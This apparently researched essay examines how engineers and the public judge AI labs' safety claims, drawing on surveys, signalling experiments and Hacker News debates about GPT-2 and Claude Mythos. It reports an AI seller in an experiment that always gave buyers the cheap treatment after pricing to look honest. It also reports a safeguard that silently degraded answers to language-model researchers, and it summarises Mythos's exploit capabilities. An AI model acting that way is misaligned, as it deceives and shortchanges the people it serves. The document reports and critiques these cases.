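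These results are limited evidence about trust in AI labs. "U.S. companies" includes businesses such as a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, and an expert asked about responsible use might think of privacy or bias rather than catastrophic risk. The 39% likewise covers experts at private companies of every kind. Pew did not weight the expert responses because there are no reliable figures on who works in AI, so the results describe only the people who answered.

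*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server, and ran the survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 of those. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

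The survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers concerned malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Smaller shares named hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI (5.1%), existential risk (3.4%), the profit motive (3.2%), and the conduct of big technology companies (2.1%). Only 0.6% named a lack of transparency about how developers build and use their models.

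O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention AI safety researchers give it. The answers can't support much of a conclusion, because respondents were asked for a single worry. A researcher who feared extinction slightly less than mass unemployment wouldn't appear in the 3.4%. The same limitation applies to the 2.1% who named technology companies. Pew asked experts about companies directly at around the same time and found that most lacked confidence in them. In the London survey itself, most respondents agreed that industry has too much influence over AI research priorities, and two-thirds said that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

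About half of the respondents (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, was inevitable. Of those who did, 2% named hype as their main worry and 5% named existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI. Among those who did not, 10% named hype and 1% named those risks. When a lab announces that it has built something too dangerous to release, the second group is probably quicker to suspect exaggeration, whatever evidence the lab provides.

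Researchers at companies cited hype more often than those at universities (7% versus 4%), although industry experts in Pew's survey had more confidence in companies. People close to the industry may well distrust its publicity but trust its engineering, though this is only a guess because the two surveys had different samples.

In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Scientists who see both have less reason to dismiss a warning as hype or to assume that a reassuring test result is false.

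The Pew and London surveys are both old now. When the London results came out, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the fieldwork predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The London fieldwork also predated the withheld models and training pauses of 2026, which could have moved trust in either direction. No comparable survey of security specialists or of the labs' employees appears to have been published.

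### The reasons people give

Surveys of overall trust measure how much people trust AI companies, but not why. If confidence fell from 45% to 35%, the drop alone wouldn't show whether the cause was a broken promise, a bad test result or dislike of a chief executive. Asking people for their reasons gives better evidence of what they base their trust on.

The most detailed answers come from engineers who review code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about code changes written largely by AI agents. Like readers of a lab's safety claims, reviewers of such code see polished work and have to decide how much effort it deserves before they know whether it is good.

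Respondents were open to AI-written code, but they wanted a change of limited scope, a reason for it that fitted the project, testing beyond the standard automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. Evidence of testing mattered to 81.2% of them, and the contributor's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub mattered to 23.4%. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when the explanation, testing or ownership is missing. A lab that publishes a conclusion about its safeguards without the method leaves similar work to its readers, who usually have no way to do it.

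This difference may change which cues engineers use. A code reviewer can run a test they doubt, but a reader who doubts a lab's internal evaluation can't rerun it, and may fall back on the reputation that reviewers claim to discount. Some developers do trust an AI product's output because of the company's reputation. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared people working without AI with people using free or paid versions of Google's Gemini, and six participants said they trusted the assistant because Google had made it. Six people are too few to establish how common this is.

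Familiarity with a product can also affect trust in the company that makes it. SciPinion, a company that polls scientific experts, asked which AI company they trusted and received 229 answers. Most of the published explanations that favor a company describe its chatbot as accurate, convenient or familiar. One respondent chose Anthropic because it had rejected a US government proposal that, by this person's account, OpenAI then accepted. Another preferred the open-source and academic community because confidence should depend on how easily others can challenge the methods and results. Few other explanations mentioned a sacrifice by the company or a way for outsiders to check its work. The poll is weak evidence about trust in safety claims, since respondents were probably thinking about whether to believe a chatbot's answers, and few seem to have had safety announcements in mind.

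The style and author of a document may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety. It also recounts about 100 interviews that Vael Gates held with AI experts in 2022. Machine-learning researchers preferred material about risk that was written by other machine-learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical. A safety announcement full of equations might therefore persuade this audience partly because it looks like their own work. Readers with little background in safety would find it hard to tell whether the measure addressed the right risk.

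Respondents reported all of these reasons themselves, and people are often wrong about what persuades them. An engineer may sincerely say that testing matters most and still judge a company less strictly if they like its products. To find out whether a cue affects people's judgments, an experimenter has to change that cue while keeping everything else the same.

### Does paying a cost make a claim more believable?

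Quek tested the four costly signaling mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about only one mechanism, with a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

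| Mechanism | Average rating at no cost | At low cost (2) | At high cost (10) | Change from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

A high cost made the threat more believable under all four mechanisms, though the increase for installment costs could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when X could recover it by keeping its word. Under the other three mechanisms, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, though these differences could also be due to chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to pay for a stronger one.

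If readers of safety announcements respond similarly, they may believe a lab that makes a token sacrifice no more than one that only makes a statement. A continuing expense, such as OpenAI's use of extra compute for monitoring, may persuade them less than its total cost would justify, because they discount future payments.

However, the table's scores can't be used to rank the mechanisms. Threats that carry no cost for X should be about equally believable, but the ratings of the four no-cost versions range from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap of 1.34 points must come mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost under three of the four mechanisms. The rating for reducible costs also had the most room to rise because it started lowest.

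The experiment made the readers' task much easier than it is in practice, because participants learned exactly how much X had paid. Someone reading about a six-week training delay has to estimate its cost, and two engineers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The experiment also tested a threat of war, which is a promise about future conduct, so the results apply more naturally to a pledge not to release a model than to a claim that a safeguard works.

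This experiment had no real sender whose sincerity participants could judge, but Quek's earlier experiments did. In those games, players with money at stake sent threats to each other, and the experimenter randomly gave some of them more resolve to fight. The more resolved players were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying it was evidence of resolve. But recipients were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats deterred 51% of recipients in an online sample and 56% in a laboratory sample at MIT, so the MIT participants were no more resistant to them.

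### When buyers can't judge quality

Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after buying it. A driver whose car runs again after a repair doesn't know whether it needed the expensive part. Safety work is similar, since a year without a disaster proves little about whether the work was effective.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran experimental markets of this kind with people in the United States. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers saw the sellers' prices and then either chose a seller and accepted that seller's treatment and charge, or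 stayed out of the market and kept 1.6.

With no rules, sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment unnecessarily, or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. Erlei tested two rules. Under "verifiability", buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. Under "liability", sellers had to fix the problem, though they could still overcharge.

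In theory, both rules should have brought every buyer into the market. Under verifiability, a seller could charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 1 either way. The seller would then have no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and buyers should be able to work this out from the prices. In practice, about 66% of buyers entered the market without either rule. Verifiability did not change this share, while liability raised it to just under 80%.

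In this experiment, verifiability means buyers can confirm what the seller did, but not whether it was the right thing to do. Many checks on AI labs have the same limit, such as reviews of whether a lab followed its own procedures. On this evidence, such checks might not increase trust much, even where more trust is warranted. Readers may respond more strongly if someone is liable when a safeguard fails.

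The liability rule was unusually strong, though. The experiment didn't allow sellers to leave a problem unsolved, so buyers didn't need to sue anyone or prove fault. No lab can offer a comparable guarantee against catastrophe. Even with the rule, more than a fifth of buyers stayed out of the market.

Erlei also replaced the human sellers with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximize the seller's profit. With no rules, 44% to 50% of buyers approached the AI sellers, compared with 66% for human sellers, but liability removed this difference.

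Under verifiability, buyers trusted one version of the AI seller when they shouldn't have. Erlei had given it data from the human markets, and like human sellers, it set prices that brought the same profit on either treatment. Two-thirds of buyers approached it, about as many as approached human sellers and significantly more than approached the other AI versions. It then always provided the cheap treatment, even to people with big problems. The buyers had reasonably inferred that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating would be honest, as most human sellers would have been. A reader who trusts a lab because it has no obvious reason to skimp on safety is making a similar inference, and could be wrong simply because the lab does the work badly.

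In a further version, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Many told it to maximize the combined payoff of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, they favored these sellers, and the market became very efficient even with no rules. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. Disclosure helped because the goal governed what the AI seller did. Readers could rely on a lab's published values in this way only if those values similarly governed the lab's conduct.

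Erlei's participants were ordinary online recruits. Around 60% of the people who began the surveys dropped out, largely because of the difficult comprehension questions. Those who remained understood the game but still benefited little from verifiability. Experts might be better at working out what a seller's incentives imply, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Ethics statements, audits and government oversight

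General statements of good intentions seem to do little to build trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues. Giving citizens general information about ethical AI in government projects had little effect on their trust or their support for the policies. Their existing trust in government and AI, and their concerns about privacy, predicted their answers better. This fits the theory of cheap talk, but participants may also have already made up their minds, in which case they might have ignored strong evidence too. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would have needed to show some participants stronger evidence.

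*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI labs, cites research for the claim that readers find a company's information more credible when it is audited than when it is self-reported. But it acknowledges that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Readers may therefore give an auditor's approval more weight than it deserves.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), examined who people want in charge of AI. In December 2025, the researchers showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint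 experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% to 44%). The preference for governments over companies was about a quarter as large and varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference between governments and companies.

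The public seems to care much more about the purpose of rules than about who applies them. This doesn't show that people believe companies' safety claims. Someone could think a lab is telling the truth and still want the government to supervise it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support AI regulation as people who didn't.

The evidence on whether such results carry over to experts is mixed. Quek cites another team's experiment in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. But in the seven-country study, people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs had a stronger preference than everyone else for governments over companies, and a weaker one for safety over innovation. Experts probably share some habits with the public, such as giving little weight to vague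 promises, but results that depend on technical knowledge are much less likely to carry over. An outside endorsement or a costly delay won't convince a security specialist that a new safeguard is effective if the specialist knows that attackers can get around it.

### An experiment on technical readers

No published experiment seems to have shown engineers or AI researchers different versions of a lab's safety announcement to find out which they believe, though such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run.

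Participants would read short announcements about a safety measure, such as a delayed release to improve defenses against theft. The experimenter would randomly vary five features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Cost to the lab | None mentioned; a one-week delay; a three-month delay |
| Who checked the claim | The lab; an outside body with access to internal records |
| Evidence | A summary of results; full results with a method others can repeat |
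| Penalty for breaking the promise | None; the lab loses a large deposit |
| Bad news | None; the lab reports a serious weakness in its own safeguards |

The size of the sacrifice needs three levels because Quek's results suggest that small and large sacrifices work differently. Half the participants would read about an invented company and half about a real lab, to show how much existing reputations matter. Lundgren and Tallberg limited their proposals to three features to keep the comparison manageable. Technical readers can probably handle five, but a pilot study should check this.

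The outcome measure matters just as much. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and scored the answers "no", "not sure" and "yes" as 1, 4 and 7. This scale is too coarse to detect small changes, and the question covers only motives. A better experiment would ask for three separate probabilities: that the lab did what it announced, that safety was its main reason, and that the measure substantially reduces the risk. An outside check might raise the first probability without affecting the third.

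Participants should also give their probabilities before they read the details, so that the experimenter can separate their starting points from their response to the evidence. Suppose one person goes from 40% to 50% after reading an announcement and another goes from 70% to 78%. Both gave the announcement about the same weight, because each person's odds rose by about half, from 2:3 to 1:1 for the first and from 7:3 to about 7:2 for the second, even though the first person's probability rose by more percentage points.

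A reasonable sample would be 600 people, with 150 each from software engineering, security, machine learning and AI safety. If each person rated six announcements, there would be 3,600 ratings. For a feature of the announcements with two versions, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on belief of about 2.3 percentage points overall, or 4.7 points within one profession. It could detect a difference between two professions only if the feature's effects on them differed by nearly 7 points, so smaller differences would need a larger sample. These estimates assume that the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and they ignore the similarity between ratings by the same person.

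If the completion rate were as low as in the London survey, the experimenter would have to invite more than 11,000 people. Low response is less damaging here than in a survey of trust levels, because participants are randomly assigned a version to read. Respondents may be unusually suspicious of labs, but they will be about equally suspicious in every group. The results might still not apply to people who ignored the invitation. Lab employees would need strong guarantees of anonymity, and the experimenter should analyze their answers separately, since some would know how such announcements are written.

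This design would show which cues persuade technical readers, but not whether those cues are reliable. To test reliability, participants could also estimate the probability that labs kept real past promises whose outcomes are known, with names and dates removed. The experimenter would score each estimate by its squared error, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% would score 0.04 if the lab kept the promise and 0.64 if it broke it. A cue would be misleading if participants gave high probabilities to promises with that cue, but labs broke those promises as often as others.

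Such a test would have to rely on a few cases, and many participants would recognize the famous ones. It would also leave out promises whose outcomes never became public, and labs may have found those the easiest to break.

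## How engineers discuss models that labs withhold as dangerous

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence of how technical readers judge safety announcements is what they write to each other. Since 2019, Hacker News users have argued about announcements that a lab has built a model but is withholding it because people might misuse it. Commenters call such models "too dangerous to release", a headline writers' phrase that appears in neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 nor Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

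### GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and expected that some researchers could build a copy, but said the delay would at least give people time to discuss the problem.

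OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't know about every threat. In a survey, people had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

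In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard reported that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly to the original announcement of GPT-2. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard instead estimated what a copy would cost. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on 8 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). Training GPT-2 in a month would therefore take about 80 GPUs, which would cost around $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By this estimate, secrecy would delay a well-funded propagandist by a couple of months and shut out small organizations altogether. Howard saw some value in the delay but didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

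### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations would use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had anything as capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

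Anthropic was mainly worried about exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos Preview could combine several flaws into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. On the first day, a Hacker News user noticed in the system card that Anthropic's written rules hadn't required the restriction. The company had used its own judgment, so outsiders had no published threshold for working out when the restriction would end.

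The withholding ended in part on June 9, when Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Approved organizations got the less restricted Mythos 5.

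In October, Amodei listed the episode among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that the company had had Mythos-class models since February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. Anthropic probably lost less than four months, because it would have spent some of that time on testing anyway.

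### What could a lab publish that would look genuine?

In AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), Hacker News users discussed an old blog post about GPT-2 hours after Fable 5 came out. One commenter, minimaxir, thought OpenAI's caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what effects fluent machine-written text would have, but called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another user, oathvz, then asked what a lab could publish that readers would accept as genuine.

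The most demanding answer came from nullc, who said the lab would have to delete its models and dissolve itself, giving up the revenue and risking lawsuits from its investors. According to benterix, convincing people was almost impossible by now, because they had stopped believing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and because the labs had set themselves against the public by predicting mass job losses. Even if the labs released something dangerous by accident, protocolture thought, nobody would believe them. Publishing safety documents and staggering releases was fine with minimaxir, as long as the lab didn't say it was doing so because the model could be dangerous. SR2Z wanted the safety document to come out with the model, without months of ominous tweets from the chief executive first.

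Almost no serious lab would pass nullc's test. A company that believes it makes AI safer by competing to build it has a reason not to dissolve, so readers learn very little from the fact that it hasn't. Doing as minimaxir asked would make announcements less irritating but less informative. Another user, aesthesia, replied that these documents exist largely to explain how a model could do harm. Readers can't judge whether a restriction fits the danger unless the lab says what the danger is.

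SR2Z's request conflicts with giving defenders a head start, because they need to hear about the danger before the release. A lab could warn them privately, which in Ding's model protects people while doing less to speed up rivals. Anthropic gave some private warnings. It briefed US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and reported flaws privately to the software's maintainers. But it also announced the model publicly, which looks like marketing.

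The answer from benterix was mostly about a different company. When a commenter elsewhere in the thread objected that Anthropic wasn't OpenAI, another replied that they were the same people. This is partly true, since Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later founded Anthropic with others.

Nobody who answered oathvz asked for an outside test or reproducible results. That is surprising, because engineers rated evidence of testing highly when Rahman and colleagues asked what they wanted from AI-written code. The people who answered oathvz may not have expected a lab to offer such evidence, or they may have thought the question was about public relations.

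### The cues commenters use

The table gives one argument on each side for seven cues that recur in these discussions. The commenters come from AbuAssar's thread and two others. Ryan5453's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the thread from launch day. In surprisetalk's *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (2026), posted that night, users reread a news story about GPT-2 in light of Mythos. The table also includes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who in June accused Anthropic of a "scare, hype, release" routine (Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*), and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, whom Platformer interviewed in April.

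| Cue | Against the lab | For the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial gain from the warning | nottorp: labs frighten governments in the hope of a legal monopoly | killerstorm: restrictions drive customers to OpenAI's rival product, Codex |
| Earlier warnings that came to nothing | EA-3167: people have been falling for this marketing for seven years | Tenoke: caution over GPT-2 was premature but right, since it is hard to tell in advance which model is too dangerous |
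| Timing | picafrost: the launch looked like a challenge to the US government's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Stamos: freely downloadable models would catch up in about six months, so defenders had to start at once |
| Outside replication | endunless: no outside source had confirmed the claims | Willison (2026): a UK government test backed them up |
| Who bears the cost of the safeguard | anVlad11: huge companies get the model without guardrails, while people who pay $200 a month get refusals | Amodei: Anthropic gave up much of its lead |
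| Technical detail | Sateeshm: the shading of the bars in a chart exaggerated the model's advantage | jjcm: 250 pages of documentation showed unparalleled hacking ability and real progress on safety |
| Match between words and later conduct | Marcus: two months later, the dangerous model was on sale | wongarsu: Fable 5 keeps handing security reviews to a weaker model, so the restriction is real |

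Timing is among the weakest of these cues, because a large company always has something going on that could explain an announcement. In April, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the government. In June, it was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. A user called JumpCrisscross accidentally demonstrated the problem in the thread that surprisetalk started. The user at first thought the 2019 headline about GPT-2 was new, and reasoned that it made sense for OpenAI to go back to scaring people because it had just struggled to raise money and the New Yorker had published an unflattering profile of Altman. This explanation was plausible but could not have been true, because the announcement was seven years old.

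The argument that a lab is withholding a model for commercial gain is stronger when it leads to a specific prediction. On launch day, two users, Sol- and taupi, wondered whether Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve it, though Sol- thought the safety argument could also be real. Ryan5453 posted the price, which was $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. OpenAI had charged more for some models, so the model wasn't too expensive to sell, but Anthropic may still have been short of chips. The shortage was probably real. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost less than half as much in June, and that Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity.

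However, a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic blocked security questions in Fable 5, a model it was already selling. It would have been easier to sell the model at a high price with its full abilities. The block is therefore better evidence of concern about misuse than the original delay was, though fear of lawsuits could also explain it. Wongarsu's complaint about the block is also more useful to other readers than most of the praise, since people who dislike a restriction have no reason to invent it.

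Commenters cite GPT-2 both as a false alarm and as a warning that came true, and neither description is quite right. OpenAI had said that it was unsure and wanted time, not that it expected a disaster, and after nine months it had found little misuse. Much more capable models caused most of the later surge in machine-written spam, fake images and cheating in schools that some commenters cited as proof that OpenAI had been right. minimaxir noted that GPT-2 was nowhere near good enough to do anyone's homework. The comparison with Mythos is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI was worried about what people might do with fluent text, while Anthropic said its model had already broken into real software. Security specialists could start checking Anthropic's claim immediately, whereas OpenAI's needed years to assess.

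Anthropic said in April that it wanted to release models of this class after building safeguards, and it did so in June. Marcus's charge that the release contradicted the warning leaves out this plan. Readers may reasonably doubt that two months was enough time to build the safeguards, but the release alone doesn't settle that. Marcus also notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the warning. Whether or not the company exaggerated this time, such a gain gives it a reason to exaggerate future warnings.

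Anthropic's $100 million in credits is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Credits cost the company only what it spends on serving the model, and they introduced some of the world's largest software buyers to a product they would later have to pay for. A company interested only in sales would have had the least reason to copy the $4 million in donations.

### Facts that outsiders could check

The debate improved when people found a claim they could check. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote on launch day that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he checked one of the company's best-known examples, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.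 OpenBSD's public list of fixes had an entry for March 25 about network packets that could crash the system. Willison found the change in the source code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old. This showed that the flaw was real and old, but not that only Mythos could have found it.

Maintainers of important software had already noticed a change in the bug reports they received. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers), as saying that about a month earlier, AI-written bug reports had gone from obvious junk to real reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good. Neither man had much reason to promote Anthropic. Their accounts could support either side, because they make the danger more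 believable but also suggest that attackers could already do a lot with publicly available models.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked two of its models to write working exploits for the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test used a simplified copy of the browser without its sandbox, a layer of protection that real attackers would also have to get past, so it measured the difference between the models, not how easily they could attack actual users.

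The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws had weaker support. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues estimated the total by assuming that the remaining reports were equally good. But Anthropic has its reviewers check the most severe-looking reports first, so the 198 may not have been typical. Outsiders couldn't check the rest because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing details of the unfixed ones would have helped attackers.

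Anthropic's partial solution was to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents that describe the secret flaws. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, and Anthropic can't later substitute a different document. It promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues admit, a hash proves only that some file existed, possibly an empty one.

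The first outside test came within a week, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found that Mythos Preview was "a step up over previous frontier models". OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reproduces the institute's findings, reports that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. After this, endunless's launch-day complaint that no outsider had confirmed anything no longer held, and commenters debated how large the step was. Some pointed out that the institute had later given a similar score to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model open to the public, and others replied that the final version of Mythos Preview had done better.

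Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month through most of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. One release included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Skeptics on Hacker News objected that an older model with an equally large budget might have found nearly as many. Mozilla's figures can't rule this out, because its engineers, whom Willison quotes, credited both better models and their own improved methods for directing them. But Mozilla did fix many more flaws than usual, which is what the restricted release was supposed to achieve.

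Some critics claimed that much cheaper models could find the same flaws. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's first progress report (*Project Glasswing*), bobbycastorama recalled a researcher who had done this with a model of about 30 billion parameters, small by current standards. The user krisbolton replied that this researcher already knew the flaw was there. The reply is strong because confirming a flaw in a known place is much easier than searching for one. For example, if 10 of a program's 10,000 files contain serious flaws, a small model that recognizes 90% of flawed files but raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones would flag 9 flawed files and about 500 sound ones. A researcher who showed it only the flawed files would see it catch 9 out of 10 and would never see the false alarms.

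The skeptics' favorite example was the curl project, where Mythos reportedly found only one minor vulnerability, while other models had found dozens. One commenter pointed out that Mythos had gone last, after the others had removed most of the vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would give each model the same untouched code, budget and instructions, and would count false alarms. It would also have to test whether the models could write exploits, since Mythos's ability to do so was the main reason for the restriction. Replications that only look for flaws don't address that reason, although Anthropic contributed to the confusion by putting the number of flaws found near the top of its announcement.

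Readers could also check predictions. In April, Stamos had said that downloadable models would match the leading ones at finding bugs within about six months. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If so, the head start was real but short, and its value depends on how many flaws people fixed in the meantime. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the number they had repaired would be a better measure of the benefit.

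### When the restriction falls on rivals

Readers who accepted a restriction on hacking could still object strongly to one on research. The 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's usefulness for people developing advanced language models, such as those building the systems that train them. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Users would see when a different model took over for cybersecurity and biology, but people developing language models would get less effective help without being told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

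Willison, who had found the April restriction necessary, was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean W. Ball calling the hidden restriction "shockingly hostile." The restriction also threatened the outside testing that had helped Anthropic's case in April, because a researcher who got a poor answer about training methods couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or had corrupted the answer.

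Willison also quotes Howard, who objected that if Anthropic really wanted to slow AI's improvement of itself, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for research on advanced AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He said Anthropic had done the opposite by keeping its best model for its own research and hindering other people's. Howard added that he did not want to slow this research down, so his proposal was a test of Anthropic's consistency.

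Howard's rule works well as a test of consistency. A restriction that burdens only competitors is equally easy for a sincere lab and an insincere one to impose, so it can't show whether the lab is sincere. The rule is less convincing as a way to stop progress. Howard claimed that under it the frontier would not advance "by definition", but other labs could use the best model to overtake its maker. The new leader would then have to stop using its own model, and the rest could overtake it in turn. Progress might be slower, but it would continue. Giving everyone the model would also conflict with keeping its hacking abilities away from attackers, unless those abilities stayed restricted.

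Within about two days, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to tell users whenever the safeguard switched them to a weaker model. It said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction itself. To its credit, Anthropic had disclosed an unpopular policy that outsiders might never have detected, but it did so deep in a very long document and changed course only after an outcry.

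### Do the labs believe their own warnings?

By October 2026, AI companies were asking for the whole industry to slow down, and many critics described the warnings as a plot to advertise the power of the companies' products, distract people from present harms, or secure rules that would keep out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all of these stories clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

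Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also names people who gave up money or position to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, quit Google.

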